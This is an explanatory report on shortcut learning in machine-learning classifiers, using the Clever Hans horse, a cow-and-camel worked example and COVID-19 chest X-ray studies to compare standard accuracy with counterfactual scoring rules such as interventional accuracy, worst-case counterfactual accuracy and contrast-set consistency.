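# Accurate for the right reasons: causal evaluation of classifiers that use predictive but spurious features

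## What does it mean for a classifier to be right for the right reasons?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as labeling a photograph "cow" or "camel" or assigning a star rating to a film review. It is right for the right reasons when what should determine its answer is also what produced it. But examples often contain another clue that usually accompanies the correct category, and a program that relies on it will score well as long as the clue is there. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that many people in Germany once believed could do arithmetic.

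Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, who had taught him to answer questions by tapping a hoof. By the summer of 1904, Hans appeared to add, spell, tell the time and know the calendar, and he answered strangers correctly even when von Osten was away. In September, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported that it had found no tricks. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments in October and November. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the English edition of a book published in German in 1907, reports the results.

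Thousands of spectators had already seen Hans answer correctly, and more correct answers would not have shown how he did it, so Pfungst changed the conditions. He showed Hans numbers on cards, sometimes letting the questioner see the number and sometimes letting only Hans see it. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when the questioner did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated them knowing the answers. In tests with large blinders, Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not.

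The clue was the questioner's head movement. Questioners leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst then gave the signal on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six trials of this kind had the same result.

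The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name "Clever Hans" from animal psychology to machine learning, where it describes a model that has learned a *shortcut*, a decision rule that relies on a clue other than the intended one. In the best-known case, which Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), an image classifier took a copyright tag as a strong sign of a horse. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had such a tag in the lower left corner, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), and the classifier failed when the tag was absent. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate research communities work on the same problem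 under different names and mostly cite only their own members.

The problem persists today. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, took recordings that researchers use to build programs for detecting illness from the voice, removed the speech, and trained classifiers on what remained. On TORGO, a set of recordings of people with and without the speech disorder dysarthria, classifiers scored 0.90 on the silent stretches and 0.82 on the full recordings, where 1 is perfect. TORGO has only fifteen speakers, though, so the test portion held about three. On smartphone recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, classifiers using the same acoustic measurements scored lower on silence (0.59) than on speech (0.74). These experiments show that the silence can contain a clue, but not whether a classifier given the whole recording uses it. Finding that out takes the kind of test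 that Pfungst ran.

### Labels, features and accuracy

Some vocabulary is necessary first. Write *x* for an input and *y* for its *label*, the category that counts as correct. A classifier is a rule *f* that turns each *x* into a prediction *f(x)*. A *feature* is any property of the input that can vary from one input to the next, such as the colour of the background in a photograph or the presence of a particular name in a text. (Engineers also use the word for numbers inside the program. Here it means a property of the input.)

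People seldom write the rule by hand. They collect *training data*, which are inputs with their labels attached, and a learning procedure adjusts the rule until its predictions fit those labels. To find out how well the rule does on inputs it has not met, they keep back some of the labelled examples as *test data*. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the holdout method. *Standard accuracy* is the share of correct predictions on held-out examples from the same source as the training data:

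accuracy = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

The textbook warns that practitioners use the test data more than once, gradually adjusting their models to it, which voids the method's statistical guarantee. The Clever Hans problem is separate because it can occur even when the test data has never been used. An unused test set from the same collection of photographs would still contain the copyright tags, just as a new list of sums would not have exposed Hans as long as the person reading it out knew the answers.

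### Core and spurious features

A *core feature* is a feature that should decide the label under the task's definition. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the available data but should not decide it. For images, *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) treats features that are always part of the object as core and features that tend to appear next to it as spurious. In a photograph of a cow, the animal's shape is core and the green pasture is spurious. The paper cites a classifier for telling cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training data stood on grass, so it learned to associate pasture with cows and failed on cows on sandy beaches.

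*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the text example, in which a program reads a film review and predicts how many stars the reviewer gave. Words of praise or complaint are core features, while an actor's name is spurious. Replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" can still change the prediction.

The word "spurious" is slightly misleading, because a spurious feature can have a real connection to the label. Pasture is good evidence of a cow in typical photographs, but a cow on a beach is still a cow. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) bases a test on this idea, which is to add a feature to an image that lacks it and ask whether the correct label changes. Adding a dog's face to a picture can make "dog" the correct label, but adding grass cannot. Tests like this still need someone to say what the correct label would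 be. This report takes the division between core and spurious features as given for now and discusses disputes about it later.

### Predicting, causing and being caused

A feature can predict a label without having any causal connection to it in either direction. Reviews offer examples of each possibility, adapted here from Veitch and colleagues, with arrows that run from cause to effect:

```
detail in a product review  →  "helpful" votes

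star rating  →  praise in a film review

star rating  ←  reviewer's taste  →  film's genre  →  actor's name in the review
```

If the label is the number of "helpful" votes a review gets on a shopping site, detail in the review is a cause of the label, because readers vote after reading it. With film reviews and star ratings the order is reversed, and praise in the text is an effect of the opinion that the stars record. An actor's name is neither a cause nor an effect of the rating. Suppose, as Veitch and colleagues do, that fans of romantic comedies give higher marks to all films than fans of horror do. If they also review more romantic comedies, Hugh Grant's name will appear more often in reviews with high ratings, although adding his name to a review would not raise its rating. Statisticians call the reviewer's taste a *confounder* because it affects both the rating and which actors the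 review mentions.

The way people collect data can produce the same kind of link. If a data set includes only films with at least a hundred reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, the horror films in the data will have unusually high scores. This happens because the cutoff excludes weaker horror films, not because the genre itself raises scores.

A core feature need not be a cause of the label. In the film reviews, praise is an effect of the rating, but it is still what the program ought to read. In photographs, the direction of causation depends on what the label means. If the label means the animal that stood in front of the camera, the animal caused the shape in the picture. If it means the word that an annotator typed after looking at the picture, the shape caused the label. The shape is the core feature in both cases. People who ask for a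 *causal* evaluation of a classifier want to know how a feature affects the prediction, rather than whether it causes the label.

### Interventions and counterfactual pairs

That arrow is hard to detect by comparing unaltered examples. Film reviews that mention Adam Sandler differ from those that mention Hugh Grant in plot, jokes, readership and probably much else, and any of these differences could explain why a classifier's predictions differ. An *intervention* avoids this problem by setting one feature to a chosen value and leaving unchanged everything that the feature does not affect.

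The exact definition uses a *structural causal model*, a list of equations with one for each variable. In the notation of Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, each variable follows the rule

X_j := f_j(Pa(X_j), N_j)

where Pa(X_j) stands for the direct causes of X_j and N_j for chance influences on it. To intervene on a variable Z, cross out its equation, write Z = z in its place, and work out all the other variables again with the chance influences as they were. Whatever depends on Z may change, and whatever does not stays as it was. Write X(z) for the input that results. Two inputs X(z) and X(z′) that differ only in the value chosen for Z, and in what follows from it, form a *counterfactual pair*. A review and a copy of it with the actor's name replaced are such a pair.

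How much of a review an intervention changes depends on the variable. Intervening on the actor's name changes only that name, while intervening on the film's genre would change the name, the plot summary and most of the adjectives. Ordinary data also contain only one review from each pair. Someone has to create the other, usually by editing the first, and can make mistakes in doing so.

Pfungst ran into both difficulties. A horse wearing blinders may fail because it dislikes them, so he had the questioner step into view and repeat the question while the blinders were still on. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not, so that tiredness could not explain a run of errors. His first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials he could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans got 72% of those doubtful trials right. Von Osten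 counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, so the flawed blinders made it seem that Hans needed no visual signal.

### The two demands

When we can intervene on features, we can define "right for the right reasons" as two requirements. A classifier's prediction should change to the new correct label when a change in the core features changes that label, and it should stay the same when only the spurious features change. Veitch and colleagues call the second requirement *counterfactual invariance* and write it as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of the spurious feature.

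Hans failed on both counts. When the questioner did not know the number on the card, Hans's taps did not match it, and when the sum was fixed at 3 + 4, he followed the movement of Pfungst's head and tapped 14 times. *ISAAC* (2026), an audit of models that predict whether a drug will interact with its target in the body, uses the same approach. It takes trained models with comparable predictive performance and compares how they respond when the same inputs are changed in two ways, first in the parts that bear on the mechanism and then in parts that should be irrelevant. Turning these responses into a single score is a separate problem.

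To be right for the right reasons, a classifier must respond to the relevant features as well as ignore the spurious ones. Consider a program that answers "cow" to every photograph. Its prediction stays the same if we remove the pasture, put the animal on a beach or paint the sky purple, so it is invariant to every spurious feature. But it is useless, because its prediction also stays the same if we replace the cow with a camel. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use a constant classifier of this kind to argue that robustness tests must check for missing responses as well as unwanted ones.

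Standard accuracy does not reliably reveal such a program. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a model that predicts "no" every day for a century. The event occurs on 25 of the 36,524 days, so the model is 99.93% accurate. Less extreme cases occur in practice. Of the 275 participants in the depression interviews that Jouaiti and Ma used, 209 were not depressed, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would be right 76% of the time. It would get about 0.66 on the score they report, which averages over both labels, if the test speakers had the same mix. With one set of acoustic measurements, their classifiers got 0.66 from full recordings and 0.67 from silence. These scores may be similar only because neither the full recordings nor the silence was much use to the classifiers.

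Real classifiers can become more like the constant classifier, which gives every input the same label. Jacobsen and colleagues tested classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes in images of handwritten digits. They altered the digits, within the limits that the training had allowed for, to make human judges read a different number. When many pixels could each change a little, about a fifth of the alterations succeeded, and the resistant classifiers agreed with the judges on less than 5% of those images. Classifiers without the special training made this error less often. Small pixel changes differ from spurious features such as a pasture or an actor's name, but in both cases, training that penalizes any response to a change can also remove responses that the task requires.

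Fawkes and Evans prove that if every input variable depends causally on the spurious one, and all the variables are discrete, then in almost all causal models the only perfectly invariant classifiers are constant, meaning that they give the same output for every input. The exceptions form a set of measure zero. Film genre may come close to meeting the first condition, since it affects nearly everything a reviewer writes. Getting a useful prediction from such a text requires either tolerating some response to the genre or choosing a narrower feature for the classifier to ignore, such as the actor's name.

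## Why does standard accuracy reward spurious features?

Standard accuracy measures how often a classifier is right, regardless of how it reached its answers. This rewards the use of a spurious feature when that feature carries information about the label that the core features lack. On data from the same source as the training data, a classifier that uses the spurious feature will score higher than one that uses only the core features, as its designers intended.

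### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels photographs "cow" or "camel", the two animals are equally common, and each photograph has three features. The shape of the head (C1) and the outline of the back (C2) are core features, but the photographs are blurry, so each indicates the correct animal only 80% of the time. The ground (S), which is grass or sand, is a spurious feature. It indicates the correct animal 85% of the time because the people who collected the photographs found most of their cows on farms and most of their camels in deserts. The features are independent given the label, so a misleading head shape doesn't change the chance that the ground is misleading.

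A classifier that follows C1 is right 80% of the time. One that follows S is right 85% of the time, so the shortcut is already ahead. Now let a classifier take a majority vote of C1, C2 and S. The head and the back both point to the correct animal in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of photographs, and then the vote is right whatever the ground looks like. They disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, where the ground decides the vote and is right 85% of the time. In the other 4% the head and the back are both misleading and the vote is wrong. The total is

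0.64 + 0.32 × 0.85 = 0.912

| Classifier | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority of C1, C2 and S | 91.2% |
| Follow S | 85% |
| Follow C1 | 80% |

Using both core features without the ground is no more accurate than using one. When the head and the back disagree, they are equally reliable and the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80. No classifier can exceed 80% without using the ground, and better training cannot recover the missing 11.2 points. All of these scores are calculated with the ground still linked to the animal, and an intervention that broke the link would change the ranking.

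In general, the most accurate classifier for a given source of data, which statisticians call the *Bayes classifier*, picks the label that is most probable given the whole input. Removing a feature cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, since a classifier could always have ignored that feature. It lowers that accuracy whenever the feature would sometimes have changed the decision for the better. This is true of both core and spurious features. In the example, using the ground would raise accuracy from 80% to 80.3% even if it matched the animal only 51% of the time.

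A weak spurious feature does not always change a classifier's decisions. If the photographs showed only the head, which indicates the right label 80% of the time, and the ground, which does so 60% of the time, the most accurate classifier would always follow the head and its accuracy would stay at 80%. But most training procedures also reward accurate probabilities. The label indicated by the head has an 86% chance of being right when the ground indicates the same label and a 73% chance when it does not, so training would still give the ground some weight.

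Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, compares accuracy based on spurious features to a puzzle about legal evidence. A company runs 80% of the buses in a city, and someone asks a court to hold it liable for a crash on that ground alone. A court that always agreed would be right more often than not, yet the percentage has no direct bearing on who caused this crash. Vandenburgh argues that training for accuracy risks producing classifiers that offer only statistical evidence of this sort, although he allows that such training may sometimes lead them to rely on the right features.

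### When the core feature is noisy

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, work out when it does emerge in a simple case. They use linear regression, which predicts a number *y* as a weighted sum β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and chooses the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. Their data come from four equations:

z = u_z  
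x₁ = bz + u₁  
x₂ = cz + u₂  
y = ax₁ + u_y

The *u* terms are independent chance influences. The core feature x₁ causes y. The spurious feature x₂ has no effect on y but correlates with it because x₁ and x₂ share the hidden cause z. If the regression uses the exact value of x₁, its weights are β₁ = a and β₂ = 0, because x₁ already contains all the information about y that x₂ has.

Now suppose that the regression sees only a blurred version of x₁, with added random noise of variance N. Then x₂ becomes useful, because it gives a separate reading of z and so helps to reconstruct x₁. If a, b, c and the variances of all the *u* terms equal 1, the formulas of Kaushik and colleagues reduce to

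β₁ = 3 ÷ (3 + 2N)  and  β₂ = N ÷ (3 + 2N)

With N = 3, the two features get equal weight. As the noise grows without limit, the core feature's weight approaches zero and the spurious feature's weight approaches one half.

They also analyze the reverse arrangement, in which the label causes the core feature, as a reviewer's opinion causes the praise in a review. Here z influences both the label y and another attribute, such as the film's genre, and that attribute produces x₂. The spurious feature now gets some weight even when x₁ is measured exactly. Two people who like a film equally will not praise it equally, so the genre still adds information about their opinion. With every constant set to 1 again, the weights are β₁ = 5 ÷ (8 + 3N) and β₂ = (1 + N) ÷ (8 + 3N).

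| Noise variance N on the core feature | Core feature causes label: β₁, β₂ | Label causes core feature: β₁, β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.63, 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.45, 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.27, 0.36 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| No limit | 0.00, 0.50 | 0.00, 0.33 |

The cow and camel example resembles the right-hand column. The animal causes the head and back seen in the photograph, but neither feature identifies the animal with certainty, so the ground is also useful for telling which animal it is.

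Real text is not a sum of four random terms, and its words are not measured with noise. Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative, but they argue that a network trained on a limited number of examples represents words imperfectly, which has much the same effect as noise. They cite an earlier experiment in which linear classifiers learned to treat "horror" as one of the most negative words in film reviews and "romance" as one of the most positive, though both words name genres, not opinions.

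They also tested the idea by damaging training data, using about 1,700 film reviews in which people had already marked the words that carried the sentiment. A simple classifier trained on the intact reviews scored 87.8% on other film reviews and 79.9% on reviews from Yelp, where people mostly rate local businesses. Replacing all the marked words in the training reviews with random words lowered accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and by 28.7 points on Yelp. Replacing the unmarked words instead lowered accuracy by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp. Standard accuracy, the film score, was therefore almost the same whether the marked or unmarked words were replaced.

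That near-tie compares unequal amounts of noise, because the reviews contain more unmarked words than marked ones. It also does not hold for another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. There, standard accuracy fell by about 20 points when noise replaced the marked words and by about 6 when it replaced the rest.

### Why a held-out test set does not help

Held-out data can expose a classifier that has memorized its training examples, but they contain the same spurious clue as the training data, as with the copyright tags on the horse photographs. In the cow and camel example, the ground matches the animal in about 85% of both the training and test photographs. A larger test set would only estimate the 91.2% and 80% accuracies more precisely, making the developer more confident in preferring the classifier that uses the ground. The test set does include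 photographs that could expose the shortcut, such as cows on sand, but they are a minority, so the average hides the classifier's errors on them.

Developers also use held-out data to choose between models and adjust settings. Delzer and Bender point out that these validation data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on those correlations still scores high in model selection and final testing. In the example, a developer who picked whichever of the three classifiers did best on validation data would pick the majority vote.

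D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a medical case in which the most accurate classifier has to use a spurious feature. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Those doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph does not show, so the ink carries information that the lesion's appearance does not. A classifier that ignored the ink would score lower on any test set from the same clinics. But the classifier is supposed to help doctors make that judgment, before they have drawn any ink.

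### Classifiers that agree on the data

D'Amour and colleagues note that in many perception tasks, the relevant parts of the input determine the label almost completely. A classifier can then reach top accuracy using only these core features. But if a spurious feature also matches the label nearly all the time, another classifier can reach the same accuracy by using it, and their scores give no reason to prefer either one.

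*Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with credit decisions. Suppose that young applicants have low incomes and older applicants have high ones. A classifier that uses only income, one that uses only age and one that uses both will make nearly the same decisions. A lender may be able to justify using income but not age. Finding out which feature a classifier uses requires holding age fixed and varying income, which means creating applicants who are rare or absent in the data.

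Sen and colleagues measure the influence of a feature by redrawing its value at random from the whole population, leaving the other features alone, and counting how often the prediction changes:

influence of feature *f* on classifier *h* = P( h(X) ≠ h(X with *f* redrawn) )

In the extreme case, half the applicants are young and poor, half are older and rich, and nobody falls in between. The classifier that uses only income and the one that uses only age then agree on every real applicant. Redrawing the age, however, produces an impossible applicant half the time. This never changes the income classifier's answer, so age has an influence of 0 there, but it changes the age classifier's answer half the time, which gives age an influence of 0.5.

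They prove a general version. Suppose some region of possible inputs contains at most a share ε of the real data, and redrawing the feature moves an input from outside the region into it with probability γ. Then for any classifier there is another that agrees with it on all but a share ε of the data and gives the feature an influence of at least γ/2. There is also one that gives it an influence of at most 1 − γ/2. The proof keeps the original predictions outside the region and assigns each label inside it by a fair coin toss. When an input moves into the region, its prediction therefore changes half the time, so the average influence over all such assignments is at least γ/2, and at least one assignment must reach the average. The bound is loose, since in the extreme case above it guarantees an influence of only 0.25, half that of the age-only classifier. But it applies to every classifier,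 including one that ignores the feature.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. In their epidemic example, early case counts determine only the growth rate of infections, β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both grow at 0.2 per day. They fit the early data equally well, but in the standard model the first infects about 30% of the population at its peak and the second less than 5%.

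The same thing happened with image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on the same photographs, changing only the *random seed*, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The copies' standard accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, their accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's standard accuracy poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated photographs.

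The pixelation experiment shows that training left the copies' behavior undetermined, but not that they used different shortcuts, because pixelation is not a spurious feature. An experiment with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, comes closer to showing that. D'Amour and colleagues trained the model 5 times and adapted each result 20 times to a task in which it rates how similar two sentences are, producing 100 versions. They then compared how similar each version rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. If a version relies on gender stereotypes, its ratings should correlate with the real share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, while scores on the ordinary test set stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. In a task about what a pronoun refers to, the correlation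 ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. A version's test score did not reliably predict how strongly it relied on gender in either task.

When several features fit the training data equally well, the learning procedure determines which ones a model uses. Neural networks tend to rely on features that are easy to fit, according to Delzer and Bender, and in images these are often textures, color casts and watermarks. Researchers have also directly tested which of two available features a language model learns to use.

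Underspecification also affects how much accuracy a model loses by avoiding a shortcut. Ignoring the ground lowers standard accuracy by 11.2 points in the cows and camels example, while switching from age to income lowers it by almost nothing in the credit example. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that requiring a model to use the right features need not lower its test score, but this applies only where the core features suffice.

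### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Zech and colleagues (2018) made an early measurement of how much a spurious feature can raise a classifier's score. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they combined chest X-rays from two American hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital achieved 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when tested on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. At a third hospital system it scored 0.815.

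In 2020, many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that these groups had often taken their positive and negative images from different collections, so any difference between the collections would predict the diagnosis. To test the effect of this, they trained similar networks on each of two data sets and tested every network on both.

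The first data set followed common practice. Its positive images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and its negative images came from 112,120 X-rays taken at the US National Institutes of Health. The second data set was meant to be better. One research team had published all its images, which came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the negative images were from a single hospital and the positive ones from several.

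| Training data | AUC on held-out images from the same data set | AUC on the other data set |
|---|---|---|
| Publications and websites, with NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks trained on the first data set lost about half of their performance above the 0.5 expected from guessing when they were tested on the Spanish images. The networks trained on the more careful data set lost even more. An ordinary held-out test would have shown near-perfect detection in both cases.

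Such a drop can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Simpler models also showed the gap. Images in publications may show more obvious disease than images from patients with a positive laboratory test, but the gap remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

They then edited images, much as Pfungst had changed one condition at a time. X-rays usually carry a small letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image from about one in a million to about one half, but lowered it for the positive image only from above 99.9% to about 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders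 of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the estimate, though not enough to change the diagnosis. These edits show what influenced particular predictions, but they do not by themselves show what share of all predictions depended on markers or shoulders.

Even the lower scores on the other data set may overstate how well the networks detect COVID-19. Networks trained to recognize a patient's sex, or the direction from which the X-ray was taken, could do so in both data sets. If either feature is linked to COVID-19 in both, a network can use it as a shortcut and still score well on data from a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

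Probably few patients were diagnosed this way. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the faulty models, but that it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because hospitals relied on laboratory tests.

Later work supports the explanation that the problem came largely from how people assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks built to detect one suspected shortcut at a time. They could tell positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts that the networks could not detect. More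 data may not solve the problem either, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), which names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe the same problem in cancer detection, where networks have recognized the staining patterns of a particular laboratory or scanner instead of the disease.

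## How can a score credit a correct answer only when the right features caused it?

DeGrave and colleagues edited a few X-rays to find what influenced particular predictions. Turning such edits into a score requires a rule for combining results from many examples. Researchers have proposed several rules, which sometimes differ on which classifier is best. In the cow and camel example, the head (C1) and the back (C2) each indicate the right animal in 80% of photographs, and the ground (S) does so in 85%. Two classifiers in this example tie under one rule but score 16 points apart under another.

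### Averaging over interventions

The simplest rule is to intervene on the spurious feature and measure accuracy again. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the result *interventional accuracy*. They write ordinary accuracy as an expected loss, where ℓ is the penalty for a prediction and D is the distribution that the data come from. Interventional accuracy replaces D with D^I, the distribution after the intervention:

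ordinary: E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ] with (X, Y) drawn from D  
interventional: E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ] with (X, Y) drawn from D^I

If a mistake costs one and a correct answer costs nothing, accuracy is one minus this loss.

Suppose the intervention puts each animal on grass or sand by the toss of a coin. The classifier that follows the ground drops from 85% to 50%, and the one that follows the head stays at 80%. The majority vote of head, back and ground is still right in the 64% of photographs where the head and back are both correct. It is right half the time in the 32% where they disagree:

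0.64 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80

The majority vote has lost its lead of 11.2 points, but it still ties with the head classifier, which ignores the ground. The two would make equally many mistakes if animals stood on random ground, but they would make them on different photographs. When the head and back disagree, the majority vote is right on one ground and wrong on the other, so it earns half a point for each such photograph. The head classifier is right on both grounds in half of these photographs and wrong on both in the rest, which also averages half a point. Averaging over interventions hides how the correct answers are distributed among the photographs, so the average cannot distinguish the two classifiers.

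Binkyte and colleagues describe interventional accuracy as favoring predictors that perform consistently across interventions, but an average does not guarantee consistency. For example, the majority vote's accuracy ranges from 96% when the ground always matches the animal to 64% when it never does. Binkyte and colleagues also note that the field lacks standard benchmarks for interventional objectives, because most evaluations use ordinary data.

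### Requiring a correct answer for every value

A stricter rule gives credit for an example only if the classifier is right whatever the spurious feature is. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, define the corresponding loss, which they call *robust error*:

robust error = E[ max over s′ of ℓ(y, M(z, s′)) ]

Here M is the model, z is the core features, and s′ ranges over every possible value of the spurious feature. When each mistake has a loss of 1, one minus robust error is *worst-case counterfactual accuracy*, the share of examples that the classifier gets right for every value of the spurious feature.

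The head classifier still scores 80%. The majority vote scores 64%, because it is right on both grounds only when the head and back both indicate the correct class. The classifier that follows the ground scores 0%, because it is always wrong on one of the two grounds.

With two grounds, interventional accuracy is the midpoint between the share of photographs that a classifier gets right on both grounds and the share it gets right on at least one. These shares are 64% and 96% for the majority vote and both 80% for the head classifier, so both classifiers have an interventional accuracy of 80%. With only two labels, the difference between these shares is the *prediction change rate*, the share of photographs whose predicted label changes when the ground does. It is 32% for the majority vote and zero for the head classifier. Counterfactual invariance means a prediction change rate of zero, whether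 or not the predictions are correct.

*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) compared average loss with worst-case loss for classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The team used an image generator to make 16 versions of each test X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages. They deliberately trained increasingly biased classifiers, for instance by deleting most of the sick men and healthy women from the training data. In nine comparisons between a classifier and a more biased one, they counted how often each loss was higher for the more biased classifier. Averaged over three runs, the ordinary loss on real images was higher in 6.33 of the nine comparisons, the average loss over the generated versions in 8.66, and the worst-case loss in 7.33.

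The average therefore tracked the bias better than the worst case did, although it is the less demanding score in theory. One likely reason is that a single badly generated image can determine a patient's worst-case result. One reported worst-case loss is also smaller than the same classifier's average over the worst tenth of versions, which is impossible, so the comparison needs some caution. Ibrahim and colleagues offer that kind of average, the mean loss over a chosen fraction of the worst versions, as a compromise. Over the worst quarter, it rose in eight of the nine comparisons. They warn that all these measures depend on how realistic and causally valid the generated images are.

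### Changing the correct answer

A program that answers "cow" to every photograph has a worst-case counterfactual accuracy of 50%, because it labels every cow correctly on either ground. A classifier that relies on the ground alone scores 0%. Showing that the program ignores the photograph requires an edit that changes the correct label.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, ask experts to make such edits. The experts take an example from the test set and change it slightly, usually so that the label changes, while keeping its incidental features. The original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, which Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, also call a bundle. They define consistency over a whole data set as

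consistency = bundles with every answer correct ÷ all bundles

One of their bundles pairs a question about which of two plant genera, Marsilea or Brabejum, contains more species with an edited version about which contains fewer. A model that has learned to connect the name "Marsilea" with the word "more" may get the original question right, but it gets no credit unless it also answers "Brabejum" to the edited question.

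In the cow and camel example, the matching edit turns the cow into a camel, or the reverse, and leaves the ground alone. The label, C1 and C2 all flip, while S stays the same. A misleading head stays misleading after the edit because the blur in the photograph has not changed. The head classifier is right on both versions in 80% of pairs. The majority vote is right on both only when the head and back are both correct, which happens in 64% of pairs. A classifier that relies only on the ground and one that always answers "cow" each give the same answer to both versions, so both score 0%.

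Contrast consistency can also miss a classifier's dependence on the ground. A classifier could read the head when the animal stands on grass and the back when it stands on sand. The ground never changes within a contrast pair, so this classifier reads the same body part both times and is right on both versions in 80% of pairs, just like the head classifier. Moving the animal to the other ground distinguishes the two, because this classifier is then right on both grounds only if the head and the back both indicate the correct class.

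| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Ground randomized | Right on both grounds | Right on both animals | Right on all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of C1, C2 and S | 91.2% | 80% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Follow S | 85% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow C1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| C1 on grass, C2 on sand | 80% | 80% | 64% | 80% | 64% |
| Always "cow" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

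A classifier gets credit in the last column only if it answers correctly for every combination of animal and ground. This is the only score in the table that both ranks the head classifier alone at the top and gives zero to a classifier that ignores the animal.

Some researchers report a model's responses to relevant and irrelevant edits separately. *Counterfactual Peptide Editing for Causal TCR--pMHC Binding Inference* (2026) does this for models that predict whether an immune cell's receptor will bind to a peptide, a short piece of protein. Its score for irrelevant edits is one minus the average change in predicted probability. Its score for relevant edits is the share of binding pairs whose prediction changes from binding to not binding after an edit to an important position. A model that always gives the same output gets a perfect 1 on irrelevant edits and 0 on relevant ones. *Faithful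 Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) applies both requirements during training, penalizing an emotion-recognition model if removing a relevant facial movement fails to shift the score in the expected direction, or if removing an irrelevant one shifts it at all.

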